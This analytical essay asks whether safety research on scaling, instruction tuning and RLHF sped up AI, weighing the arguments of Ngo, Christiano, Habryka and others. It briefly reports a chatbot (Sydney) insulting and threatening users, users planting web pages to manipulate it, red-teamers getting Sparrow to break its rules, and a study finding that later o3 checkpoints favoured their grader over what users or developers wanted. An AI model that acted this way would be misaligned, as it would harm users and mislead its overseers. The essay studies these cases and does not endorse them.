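In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3 founded Anthropic. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that some of them had noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter, and had calculated that the computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year. The scaling laws made the link between size and capability precise and were part of the justification for training GPT-3.

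Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote in a statement to a US Senate forum that the company exists largely because its founders believe safety research on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems is necessary. A key goal in the forum post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* is to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which is close to Bostrom's idea of advancing protective technology faster than dangerous technology.

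A commenter on Ngo's essay cites an interview in which Amodei said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of accelerating the race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this restraint. He also says that Amodei originally intended the company not to advance capabilities but never discussed this publicly, which made it harder for anyone to object when the company changed course.

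Anthropic has since reversed course. By 2026 its models, such as Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, were among the most capable in the world. Ngo notes that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the change.

The founding rationale made this change likely. If safety researchers need the most advanced models, their employer has to keep building them, and each new generation costs more. *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher's plan for making AI safety succeed, lists "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities" among the early tasks and warns against running short of computing power or botching a major training run. A company can follow this plan sincerely and still do much the same capability work as a competitor that doesn't care about safety. Any difference between the two then has to come from how the company uses its models and how much of its effort goes into safety.

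### Would others have built them anyway?

Other companies were already building larger models before GPT-3. Nvidia had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, and Google had trained one with 11 billion. Rae and colleagues credit another group with independently finding similar scaling laws for recurrent networks, an older design. Falling hardware costs would also have made a model like GPT-3 affordable to more and more organizations.

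Hao disagrees, arguing that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, could have started the race to build such expensive models. Ngo thinks she underestimates Moore's law, the long-running trend of computing getting cheaper. But DeepMind's example gives her some support, because DeepMind had money and excellent researchers and still mostly ignored GPT-2.

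GPT-3 took about ten times as much computing power to train as any earlier language model. If the largest training runs were growing tenfold each year, as Anthropic's founders calculated, GPT-3 arrived about a year earlier than the trend would predict. This estimate is crude, because the trend covered AI models in general and language models may have lagged behind it. GPT-3 also inspired imitators, so its effect may have been larger. One of Ngo's commenters estimates that the safety community accelerated AI by two to four years in total, at most. Nobody can check either figure, but both imply that safety-minded people made large language models arrive sooner and that others would have built them eventually.

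Ngo has a good reply to the claim that someone else would have built the larger models anyway. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the person most likely to do so was often another researcher who cared about safety and was making the same excuse. If all of them had held back, they would have delayed larger models for longer than any one of them could have alone.

### The overhang argument

Some people defend early scaling even if it did speed up AI. They worry about an overhang, a stock of unused money, hardware or ideas that would let developers improve AI very suddenly. Suppose companies become willing to spend $10 billion on a training run once they see what AI can do. They can scale up a thousandfold almost at once if the largest run so far cost $10 million, but only tenfold if it cost $1 billion. By the formula Kaplan and colleagues found for computing power, the thousandfold jump would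 lower the loss by 29%, and the tenfold jump by 11%.

Christiano has made this argument about both RLHF and scaling. He would much rather that the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to increase suddenly. Defenders of the argument admit that early scaling brings dangerous AI closer. But they claim that progress will be slower once dangerous AI is close, which would give researchers and governments more time to work with systems that are nearly dangerous.

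The argument looks weak in hindsight, at least for hardware. Under Moore's law, the price of computing power halves about every two years, so a four-year pause in building larger models would cut it to about a quarter. When training runs were growing tenfold a year, they grew fourfold in about seven months. Most of the overhang was money that companies hadn't yet chosen to spend, and seeing impressive models persuaded them to spend it. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Early scaling used up some of the overhang, but it also helped bring in the money for far more chips.

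Ngo also complains that people applied the argument to whatever they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would limit progress later. He remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the hardware overhang. He later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of hardware.

Several researchers now think AI could soon improve its own software so quickly that progress would take off without any new chips. A shortage of hardware would then offer much less protection. For this reason Marks, who disagrees with Ngo about much else, calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter replies that having fewer chips would slow even a software takeoff. The commenter thinks this seems very valuable but must be weighed against the harm of the takeoff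 starting sooner. A third thinks the timing has turned out about as badly as it could, because AI will probably begin to automate AI research just as the supply of chips is growing fastest.

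## Instruction tuning and the chat assistant

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out written requests. Most people have little use for a model, even a larger one, until it does what they ask. In 2021 and 2022, some researchers worked on instruction tuning to make models better at unfamiliar tasks, and others to build an assistant they could study and make safer. The two groups published within months of each other, so this case gives unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the safety researchers.

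### One request, before and after training

Suppose someone gives a base model the prompt "Please translate this sentence to French: The dog runs." Text like this often comes from a page of exercises, so the model may well continue with another sentence to translate. It might give the correct answer, "Le chien court", a probability of only 2%. Developers then fine-tune the model on many requests paired with good answers, and each training step makes good answers a little more likely. Afterward, the model might give "Le chien court" a probability of 90%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a change large enough for a user to notice.

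Training has changed the text the model predicts after a request, without teaching it any French. If the user had first typed a few English sentences with their translations, the base model would probably have translated the next one. The change isn't specific to French, so it may carry over to tasks that the training left out.

Bai and colleagues write that one might hope a truly helpful model would do as well without examples in its prompt as an unaligned model does with them. They imply that their own assistants did not meet this standard.

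### Two capability projects

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (September 2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tested whether instruction tuning carries over to new tasks. They wanted to make language models better at tasks when the prompt contains no examples, which they said would bring the models to a broader audience. They collected 62 datasets and sorted them into 12 types of task, such as translation, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, most of which phrased the task as an instruction. They then trained a 137-billion-parameter model on some types and tested it on a type they had left out.

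The instruction-tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt and FLAN used the best-performing wording of each instruction. On 10 datasets, FLAN beat GPT-3 even when only GPT-3 was given examples. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores, a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

Wei and colleagues also tried removing the instructions from the training, so that the model saw only "The dog runs" followed by "Le chien court". It did substantially worse on new types of task, so practice at many tasks wasn't enough. Tuning also did little for tasks that already consisted of finishing a sentence, which a base model can do without an instruction. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven datasets of this kind. Both results suggest that the training was mostly elicitation, teaching the model to recognize what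 people were asking for.

The effect of tuning also depended on the model's size. Tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at new tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up all of a small model's capacity.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a similar model from BigScience, an open research collaboration. Its developers invited other researchers to write prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions did. T0 had 11 billion parameters and GPT-3 had about 16 times as many, but T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task T0 hadn't been trained on. T0 had a different design from FLAN and more varied prompts, so FLAN's poor results at 8 billion parameters don't establish a minimum size for other models.

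The T0 paper describes Google's FLAN as concurrent work with a similar research question. It also cites earlier work by Mishra and colleagues, who had trained a model on instructions for 61 narrower tasks. At least three groups therefore had the basic idea by October 2021, and the FLAN and T0 papers both justified it on the grounds that it improved performance.

### Assistants built for safety research

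Anthropic's first assistant followed in December 2021. Askell and colleagues define an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness includes asking follow-up questions and redirecting ill-informed requests. An honest assistant should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and shouldn't mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

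Askell and colleagues turned their base models into assistants with a 4,600-word prompt, which two of them had written without much planning. None of the prompt's invented conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. So a large base model could act as a passable assistant without further training. But the researchers expected prompting to have significant limits. For example, a model that only imitates an honest assistant might falsely imply that it can book a flight.

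Richard Ngo objects to calling this alignment research. In *What just happened?*, he argues that Anthropic was inventing assistants in order to have something to make safe, rather than making existing assistants safer. This is a fair description of the project. Askell and colleagues wanted to align current models before stronger ones, and they argued that repeated failure to do so would be a persuasive reason for more caution about building larger models. Despite these reasons, the work still had the side effect of advancing capabilities, because the assistant they wanted was also a very useful product.

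OpenAI had a basic instruction-tuned model in use before it published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. Ouyang and colleagues mention that customers had been using earlier versions of InstructGPT, trained only by supervised fine-tuning on people's example answers, and that those customers' requests became training material for the later versions. The safety researchers at OpenAI may therefore not have trailed Google.

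DeepMind's version, Sparrow, came out in September 2022. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started from a prompted model with 70 billion parameters and gave it 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. People picked the best of several replies in one task, and in another they tried to get the model to break a single rule they were shown. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgment, then used both reward models to train Sparrow. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

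Sparrow could also search Google and show its evidence, and raters found that this evidence supported its factual answers 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues borrowed Anthropic's three criteria but replaced "honest" with "correct", because their methods didn't address honesty directly.

Demis Hassabis, a co-author of the Sparrow paper, had expected the training to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo quotes him as later saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Sparrow's results give this claim some support, because people preferred the version trained with reinforcement learning to versions that relied on prompting or supervised fine-tuning alone, but they don't show that the other versions were unusable.

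### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's closest ancestor was probably *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021), for which OpenAI built a text-only browser that let GPT-3 search the web, follow links, scroll and save quotations. People used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and the model learned to imitate them. Labelers then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. The best version drafted 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

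The main safety reason for the browser was that labelers can judge whether quoted sources support an answer much more easily than they can judge whether the answer is true. Nakano and colleagues also thought this approach could lead to debate between models. They thank Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy. They also had a more ordinary motive, writing in their introduction that such systems could become one of the main ways people learn about the world.

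John Schulman, one of the project's leaders, argued that models would be more honest if they could look things up, as Ngo, who was at OpenAI by then, remembers it. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A commenter on Ngo's essay who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously not a good theory of how the work would help.

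The test results partly support the commenter. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and it beat every version of GPT-3 the researchers tried. Nakano and colleagues picked two examples to show a success and a failure. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, GPT-3 gave no comment, while WebGPT repeated an unreliable source's claim that thought can make wishes come true. Searching gave the model more facts but didn't make it more careful about asserting them. The researchers also warned that citations make an answer look authoritative, and that training rewards a model for choosing references that labelers will find convincing.

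A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". The question-and-answer format and the preference training already existed, and OpenAI left out the browsing, which was unreliable. Ngo also understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. This account is second-hand and the researcher is unnamed, but it fits the published record, which shows, for example, that Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT. If the account is right, OpenAI dropped the sources that let people check WebGPT's answers, which had the clearest safety rationale, and made a good product from the rest.

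### How little data it takes

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta and several universities tested how much training an assistant needs. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. They chose varied questions but kept the answers in a consistent style.

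People compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples. It could hold a coherent conversation even with no conversations in its training data, and adding 30 made it much better at this.

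Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. This makes Hassabis's remark look too strong. The WebGPT paper had reported something similar, because careful tuning of the imitation-only version closed much of its original gap with the version trained by reinforcement learning. Still, people preferred GPT-4 to LIMA in 57% of cases, so preference training may well have been worthwhile for a company that wanted the best chatbot.

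Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. A thousand general examples can produce a pleasant assistant, but they are a poor way to make a model good at mathematics. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares one copy of a small model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with others trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The specialized training worked much better on school mathematics and multi-step questions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews further studies and concludes that much of the difference between base and aligned models lies in a small set of stylistic words, but that reasoning ability may not be so superficial.

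If a thousand examples are enough to train a chat assistant, anyone with a strong base model could easily have built one. But this is partly hindsight, because choosing the right examples is much easier once someone has shown what a good assistant sounds like. By 2023 that was widely known, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately wrote their answers in that style.

### Would it have come anyway?

Basic instruction tuning would almost certainly have been developed within months even without safety researchers. FLAN and T0 appeared before Anthropic's assistant and the InstructGPT paper, and their developers had ordinary capability goals and ordinary resources. Once researchers had models like GPT-3, which contained a great deal of knowledge but did not follow requests, the problem was obvious to anybody who used one. The evidence that a gain labeled as safety work would have arrived without safety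 researchers is stronger here than for any other technique in this report.

The case is weaker for the chat assistant. FLAN and T0 were trained on academic datasets with short, checkable answers, while people mostly want help with emails, recipes and code. Ngo's objection about larger models applies here too. Safety-minded researchers were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed in 2022, so these systems can't show what would have happened without those researchers.

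But other companies were also building chatbots, including Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3, which Glaese and colleagues compare with Sparrow. Both could look things up, and LaMDA's developers used supervised learning and ranking instead of reinforcement learning. A competitor would probably have combined a chatbot like these with instruction tuning before long, especially if a few dozen good conversations help as much as they did for LIMA. The timing is a matter of judgment, but a year or so seems more plausible than five, since the ingredients were public and the commercial reward was large.

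The safety researchers also produced some safety benefits that the capability projects didn't aim for. They wrote down what an assistant should refuse and measured how often people could make it misbehave. But Sparrow's training could worsen some biases even as the model got better at following rules, and its developers said the rules needed much more work before real-world use. Still, LIMA's results suggest that refusals take more effort than helpfulness. Its developers answered 13 harmful or toxic requests among its 1,000 training examples with full or partial refusals. The model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent.

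## How much did preference learning speed up AI?

If other companies would have built a good chat assistant within a year or so, safety researchers can't have brought powerful AI forward by much more than that by building one first, and the true figure could be far smaller. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had the most detailed argument about this in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, in the comments under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. They eventually quantified their disagreement.

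Christiano thinks RLHF did little for AI companies' revenue at the time. He argues that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that cruder fixes can deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then plenty of other people would have had reasons to develop it. He also expects the side effects of safety research in general to be small, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and because extra people add less when many others are already working on the same thing.

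In a footnote added long afterward, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He guesses that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and cut the time to powerful AI by a few days.

This baffled Habryka. He thought RLHF was more or less the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of that. He also doubted that anyone else had been about to do the same work. The only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but this barely weakens his argument, because Geoffrey Irving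 led that project after starting OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, asking how much credit it left for GPT-3, Google, better chips and the existence of OpenAI. Habryka replied by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organizations and the rest spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could easily change by half from year to year, and that about half of that change depended on which products took off. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of this, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

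Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5% of all AI investment. Christiano said he could probably agree to that, since he hadn't realized how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He also conceded a statistical point that makes it less absurd than it sounds to credit many different events with large effects. When causes are independent, the squares of their typical effects add up, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

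They still disagreed about what effect the money would have. Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5% rise in investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if the rise lasted only a year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release, including its other effects, would bring AGI forward by one to four weeks overall.

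Habryka guessed that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because much of it would go straight into building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly affected the race between companies, and he expected the extra investment to attract more. He estimated a total speedup of 8 to 16 weeks.

| Assumptions | AGI arrives sooner by |
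|---|---|
| $10 billion more in a single year | under 1 week |
| A 2–5% rise in total investment | 1–2 weeks |
| The same rise, with money 3–5 times as effective | 3–10 weeks |
| Habryka's total for ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Habryka's total, with half the credit going to RLHF | 4–8 weeks |
| Habryka's total, with a tenth of the credit going to RLHF | about 1 week |

Most of the gap between the two men's estimates for ChatGPT comes from the multiplier, which is little more than a guess. Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about it. The estimates also depend on the total for AI investment. One commenter thought that total was far too high, because $50 billion at each of four big technology companies would pay for about 55,000 AI workers per company, out of total staffs of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for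 startups gives $150 billion, which would make ChatGPT's share about 7%, or a speedup of around three weeks at Christiano's rate.

But the estimate of RLHF's effect depends most on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. If a chatbot trained by imitation would have caused almost as much excitement, RLHF's share might be a tenth or less, and even Habryka's estimate would shrink to about a week.

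Another check on these figures doesn't depend on how much money ChatGPT brought in. Christiano thought the public would have discovered how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought the entire investment boom forward by 15 weeks, AGI would arrive at most about 15 weeks sooner, and probably less, because some of the research and chip development it needs was already under way and wouldn't have happened any sooner. Habryka's estimate is close to that maximum. If the world would otherwise have waited a year for a similar product, the maximum rises to a year.

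This is a useful check because $10 billion now looks like a very low figure. Habryka raised it by half within weeks, after news that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product in history. By 2026, according to figures cited in Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, five technology companies were investing more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. But ChatGPT is responsible only for the months by which it brought this boom forward.

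The ceiling doesn't account for changes in who takes part in the race, which worried Habryka more than the lost weeks. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the existing AGI labs, and he expected regulation to be much harder with both of them committed to the race. But another commenter suggested that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't.

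### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano's main evidence was two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The direct comparisons he had seen on similar tasks suggested a real but modest improvement. He thought ChatGPT took off for other reasons: it was designed for conversation with ordinary users, it was very easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

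OpenAI had already fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so comparing the two models shows roughly what reinforcement learning added but understates what human feedback contributed as a whole. The comparison is also uncertain because OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data. Users disagreed about the difference. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying. Text-davinci-003 came out only a few days before ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it would have attracted wide attention without a free chat interface.

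In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on conversations without RLHF, and he took its behavior as proof that the next best method after RLHF produced a commercially unviable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. For example, Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't, even though they hadn't been trained with RLHF either.

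Sydney is weaker evidence than Habryka suggested. He relied on an outside observer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, a guess that Ngo repeated as fact in 2026. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find, so it was open to kinds of abuse that ChatGPT wasn't.

Still, the episode prompted what may be the best suggestion in the discussion. A commenter guessed that RLHF's good answers are only modestly better than imitation's, but that RLHF does more to prevent bad ones. Companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by its worst answers, so this would explain how RLHF could add little on ordinary tests and still matter a great deal commercially. It also fits the results for Meta's assistant LIMA, which was pleasant to talk to but often mishandled malicious requests. If the commenter is right, RLHF's safety and commercial benefits both came largely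 from preventing bad answers.

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, is evidence for Christiano's view. It impressed many users and seemed to rely mostly on prompting and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue. But nobody in the discussion knew whether the company had also used RLHF, and people who want entertainment may put up with odd answers that they wouldn't accept from a search engine.

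Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about John Schulman, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. Christiano said Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well, and would have made ChatGPT or something equally good without the earlier RLHF work. Habryka pointed out that Schulman also cared about safety, and guessed that he would have stayed away if people had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

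John Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for practical safety research, and led the development of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. Without safety research on preference learning, he would probably still have tried PPO on language models eventually, but he might have taken longer to combine it with a reward model built from human comparisons.

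### A misread comparison

Ngo sides with Habryka. His main evidence against Christiano's claim about imitation is OpenAI's report that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo adds, citing a chart in the InstructGPT paper, that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result would badly undermine Christiano's claim, because a model trained by imitation would have lost to one less than a hundredth of its size.

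But Ngo misread the chart. Ouyang and colleagues scored every model by how often labelers preferred its outputs to those of the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, which served only as a common baseline. The model that lost to the small InstructGPT was plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note that the two models differ only in that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on human data. The famous result therefore combines the effects of imitation and preference training, and can't show how much better one is than the other.

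A fairer comparison is between models of equal size, where labelers preferred InstructGPT to the fine-tuned model 73.4% of the time. That is a clear advantage, and Christiano's "nearly as well" seems to overstate how well imitation works. But the advantage is far from equivalent to a hundredfold difference in size.

Beth Barnes, one of the people who had suggested the WebGPT project, also pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please its labelers and then asked labelers to judge it. Ngo at first said this didn't change his point much, then conceded that it could lower the hundredfold figure a lot. Ouyang and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Overfitting to particular labelers was therefore probably not the main reason for the preference, although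 the new labelers may have shared the old ones' tastes.

Another result in the same paper supports Christiano's argument. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections of academic tasks and tested these versions on customers' requests. They won just 30% and 27% of comparisons against the model that had only imitated contractors' answers. Training on realistic requests instead of academic tasks thus improved the model about as much as adding the preference stage did. A company with no interest in RLHF could have made that change by hiring people to write good answers.

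### "Someone else would have done it"

By 2026 the argument had widened from RLHF to safety research in general. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers drove so much of AI's progress that the distinction between alignment and capability research has lost most of its meaning. He doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he is more confident that the people responsible reasoned badly about what would have happened without them. Anyone can think of a scenario in which their work helps a little, nobody can check it, and money, prestige and the wish to make a difference all give people reasons to believe it. He compares these people to an investor who says the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts.

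Ngo considers Christiano's post an example. Christiano played down RLHF's importance without discussing the large effects reported in a paper he had recently co-written. According to Ngo, the original version of the post didn't mention ChatGPT either. These are fair complaints about the post, though Christiano discussed the evidence on ChatGPT at length in the comments.

As a remedy, Ngo wants safety researchers to treat any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate as a rationalization, unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for instance by publicly criticizing an employer. A commenter objected that the people Ngo criticizes already agreed that speeding up AI was bad, other things being equal, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm. The commenter said Ngo would have to compare the two to show that these people failed by their own standards. Ngo replied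 that he couldn't, because the comparison depends on the same uncertain counterfactuals.

The commenter seems right that this is a serious gap. Ngo's rule would also count against his own side, since the claim that RLHF sped up AI is also about a counterfactual. During the discussion, Ngo learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had praised OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries, apparently for measuring how far a model could be optimized against a reward model before the reward model failed. Ngo said this moved him somewhat toward seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

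Safety-minded people held back at least one technique, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes it better at hard problems. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream but didn't publicize it widely for fear of accelerating AI. A commenter who had urged EleutherAI, an open research group, to keep it quiet now doubts that this made much difference and isn't sure it would be worth doing again. Other people spread the idea anyway. The silence might have delayed it by a year or so, but quite possibly by much less.

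Unlike the publication of RLHF, decisions not to publish rarely become known, so it is hard to tell how much restraint achieves. For example, members of a research group in Prague told Ngo's readers that in early 2023 they had discussed several ways to improve language models, wrote none of them up, and got almost no credit for holding back.

### What safety got in return

In response to Ngo, Sam Marks of Anthropic said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices made things worse, he ought to change his career. But he thought Ngo had assumed, without a careful analysis, that the safety benefits were close to zero.

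Marks regards some acceleration as unavoidable. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, and he expects that even progress on much deeper problems would improve today's products. If so, showing that alignment work sped up AI does not by itself show that the work was a mistake. He also thinks things could be a lot worse. Current AI systems could do great damage but mostly don't, and he thinks this is chiefly because they refrain. They could also have been almost useless for work that no computer can score, such as investigating how another AI behaved.

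He also defends RLHF as the right place to start. If researchers had gone straight to debate between AI systems and the resulting model had behaved well, they couldn't have told whether the arguments had helped or whether any training on human judgments would have had the same effect.

Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of that to luck. He also says that Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike justified RLHF as a step toward more ambitious methods of oversight, and that those methods more or less never came. Christiano had admitted part of this in 2023. He had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was off by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and only seemed to start working later. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having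 had much impact, since safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

This weakens the defense of RLHF more than Christiano allows. If other people would have developed it a little later, the harm was small, but safety researchers also gained only a short head start, and the follow-up work they did in that time mostly failed. One of Ngo's commenters calls it a kind of accounting fraud to take credit for the good effects of one's actions while saying the bad ones would have happened anyway. Christiano's best reply is that starting early also pushed companies toward a method whose reward researchers can deliberately change, and which is cleaner and more flexible than the improvised ones they might have settled on.

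He also predicted that RLHF would help researchers produce realistic examples of models misleading the people who oversee them. Recent work supports this prediction for reinforcement learning more broadly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader wanted.

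Safety researchers have feared this failure from the beginning, because the grader only approximates what people want. The finding makes Marks's point about restraint less reassuring, since a model may avoid causing harm partly because its graders reward that. But the run included no safety training, so the experiment can't show whether preference training worsens the problem or would have corrected it. Researchers can still use the experiment to measure the problem, which is the kind of benefit Christiano had hoped for.

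### Legible and illegible problems

Another argument against RLHF is that, although it solved real problems, companies would have solved them anyway. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. They may overlook or fail to understand an illegible problem, so they may well deploy the AI regardless. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai thinks such work can have negative value, much like capability research, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

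Suppose chatbots are too rude and unreliable to sell, and dangerous AI arrives five years after someone fixes this. If safety researchers fix it in 2022, dangerous AI arrives in 2027. If they leave it to product teams, who fix it in 2024, dangerous AI arrives in 2029. Either way, the world gets five years of experience with useful chatbots, but in the second case researchers also get two more years to work on problems that customers don't complain about.

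Dai expects Christiano to answer that solving the less obvious problems sometimes depends on solving the obvious ones. For example, researchers may need to align current models before they can learn to supervise stronger ones. Dai would question how promising the methods for supervising stronger models are, and would ask whether there are even less obvious problems that are safer and more valuable to work on. One reader went further and argued that progress on the obvious problems often makes the less obvious ones worse, with RLHF as the main example.

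Other readers doubted that leaders would stop for a problem just because they could see it. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. A commenter on *What just happened?* raised the same doubt, pointing out that a problem can be obvious enough that a company wants to fix it but not obvious enough that the world pauses until someone does. If companies will deploy a flawed system anyway, fixing the flaw early speeds up deployment less, and prevents more harm, than it would if they waited for a fix. The commenter accepted a weaker version of the argument, that work on legible problems makes less difference than it seems to because other people will take it up.

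Marks's account of Anthropic supports the weaker version. He says alignment work on commercial models is often interchangeable with capability work, in that the company can move people who aren't mainly motivated by safety onto it. He still wants safety researchers to do some of it, because they learn how real systems behave and might otherwise miss simple improvements.

Dai adds that work on a problem can quickly go from helpful to harmful once the problem becomes legible, and RLHF's history fits this fairly well. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training on human judgments was impractical, and companies had no product that needed it. By 2022, OpenAI had paying customers who wanted models to follow instructions, and the problem was obvious. The early experiments with robots and summaries are therefore easier to defend than the later work to turn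 RLHF into a product, which OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fund.

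## AI feedback, step-by-step grading and automated alignment research

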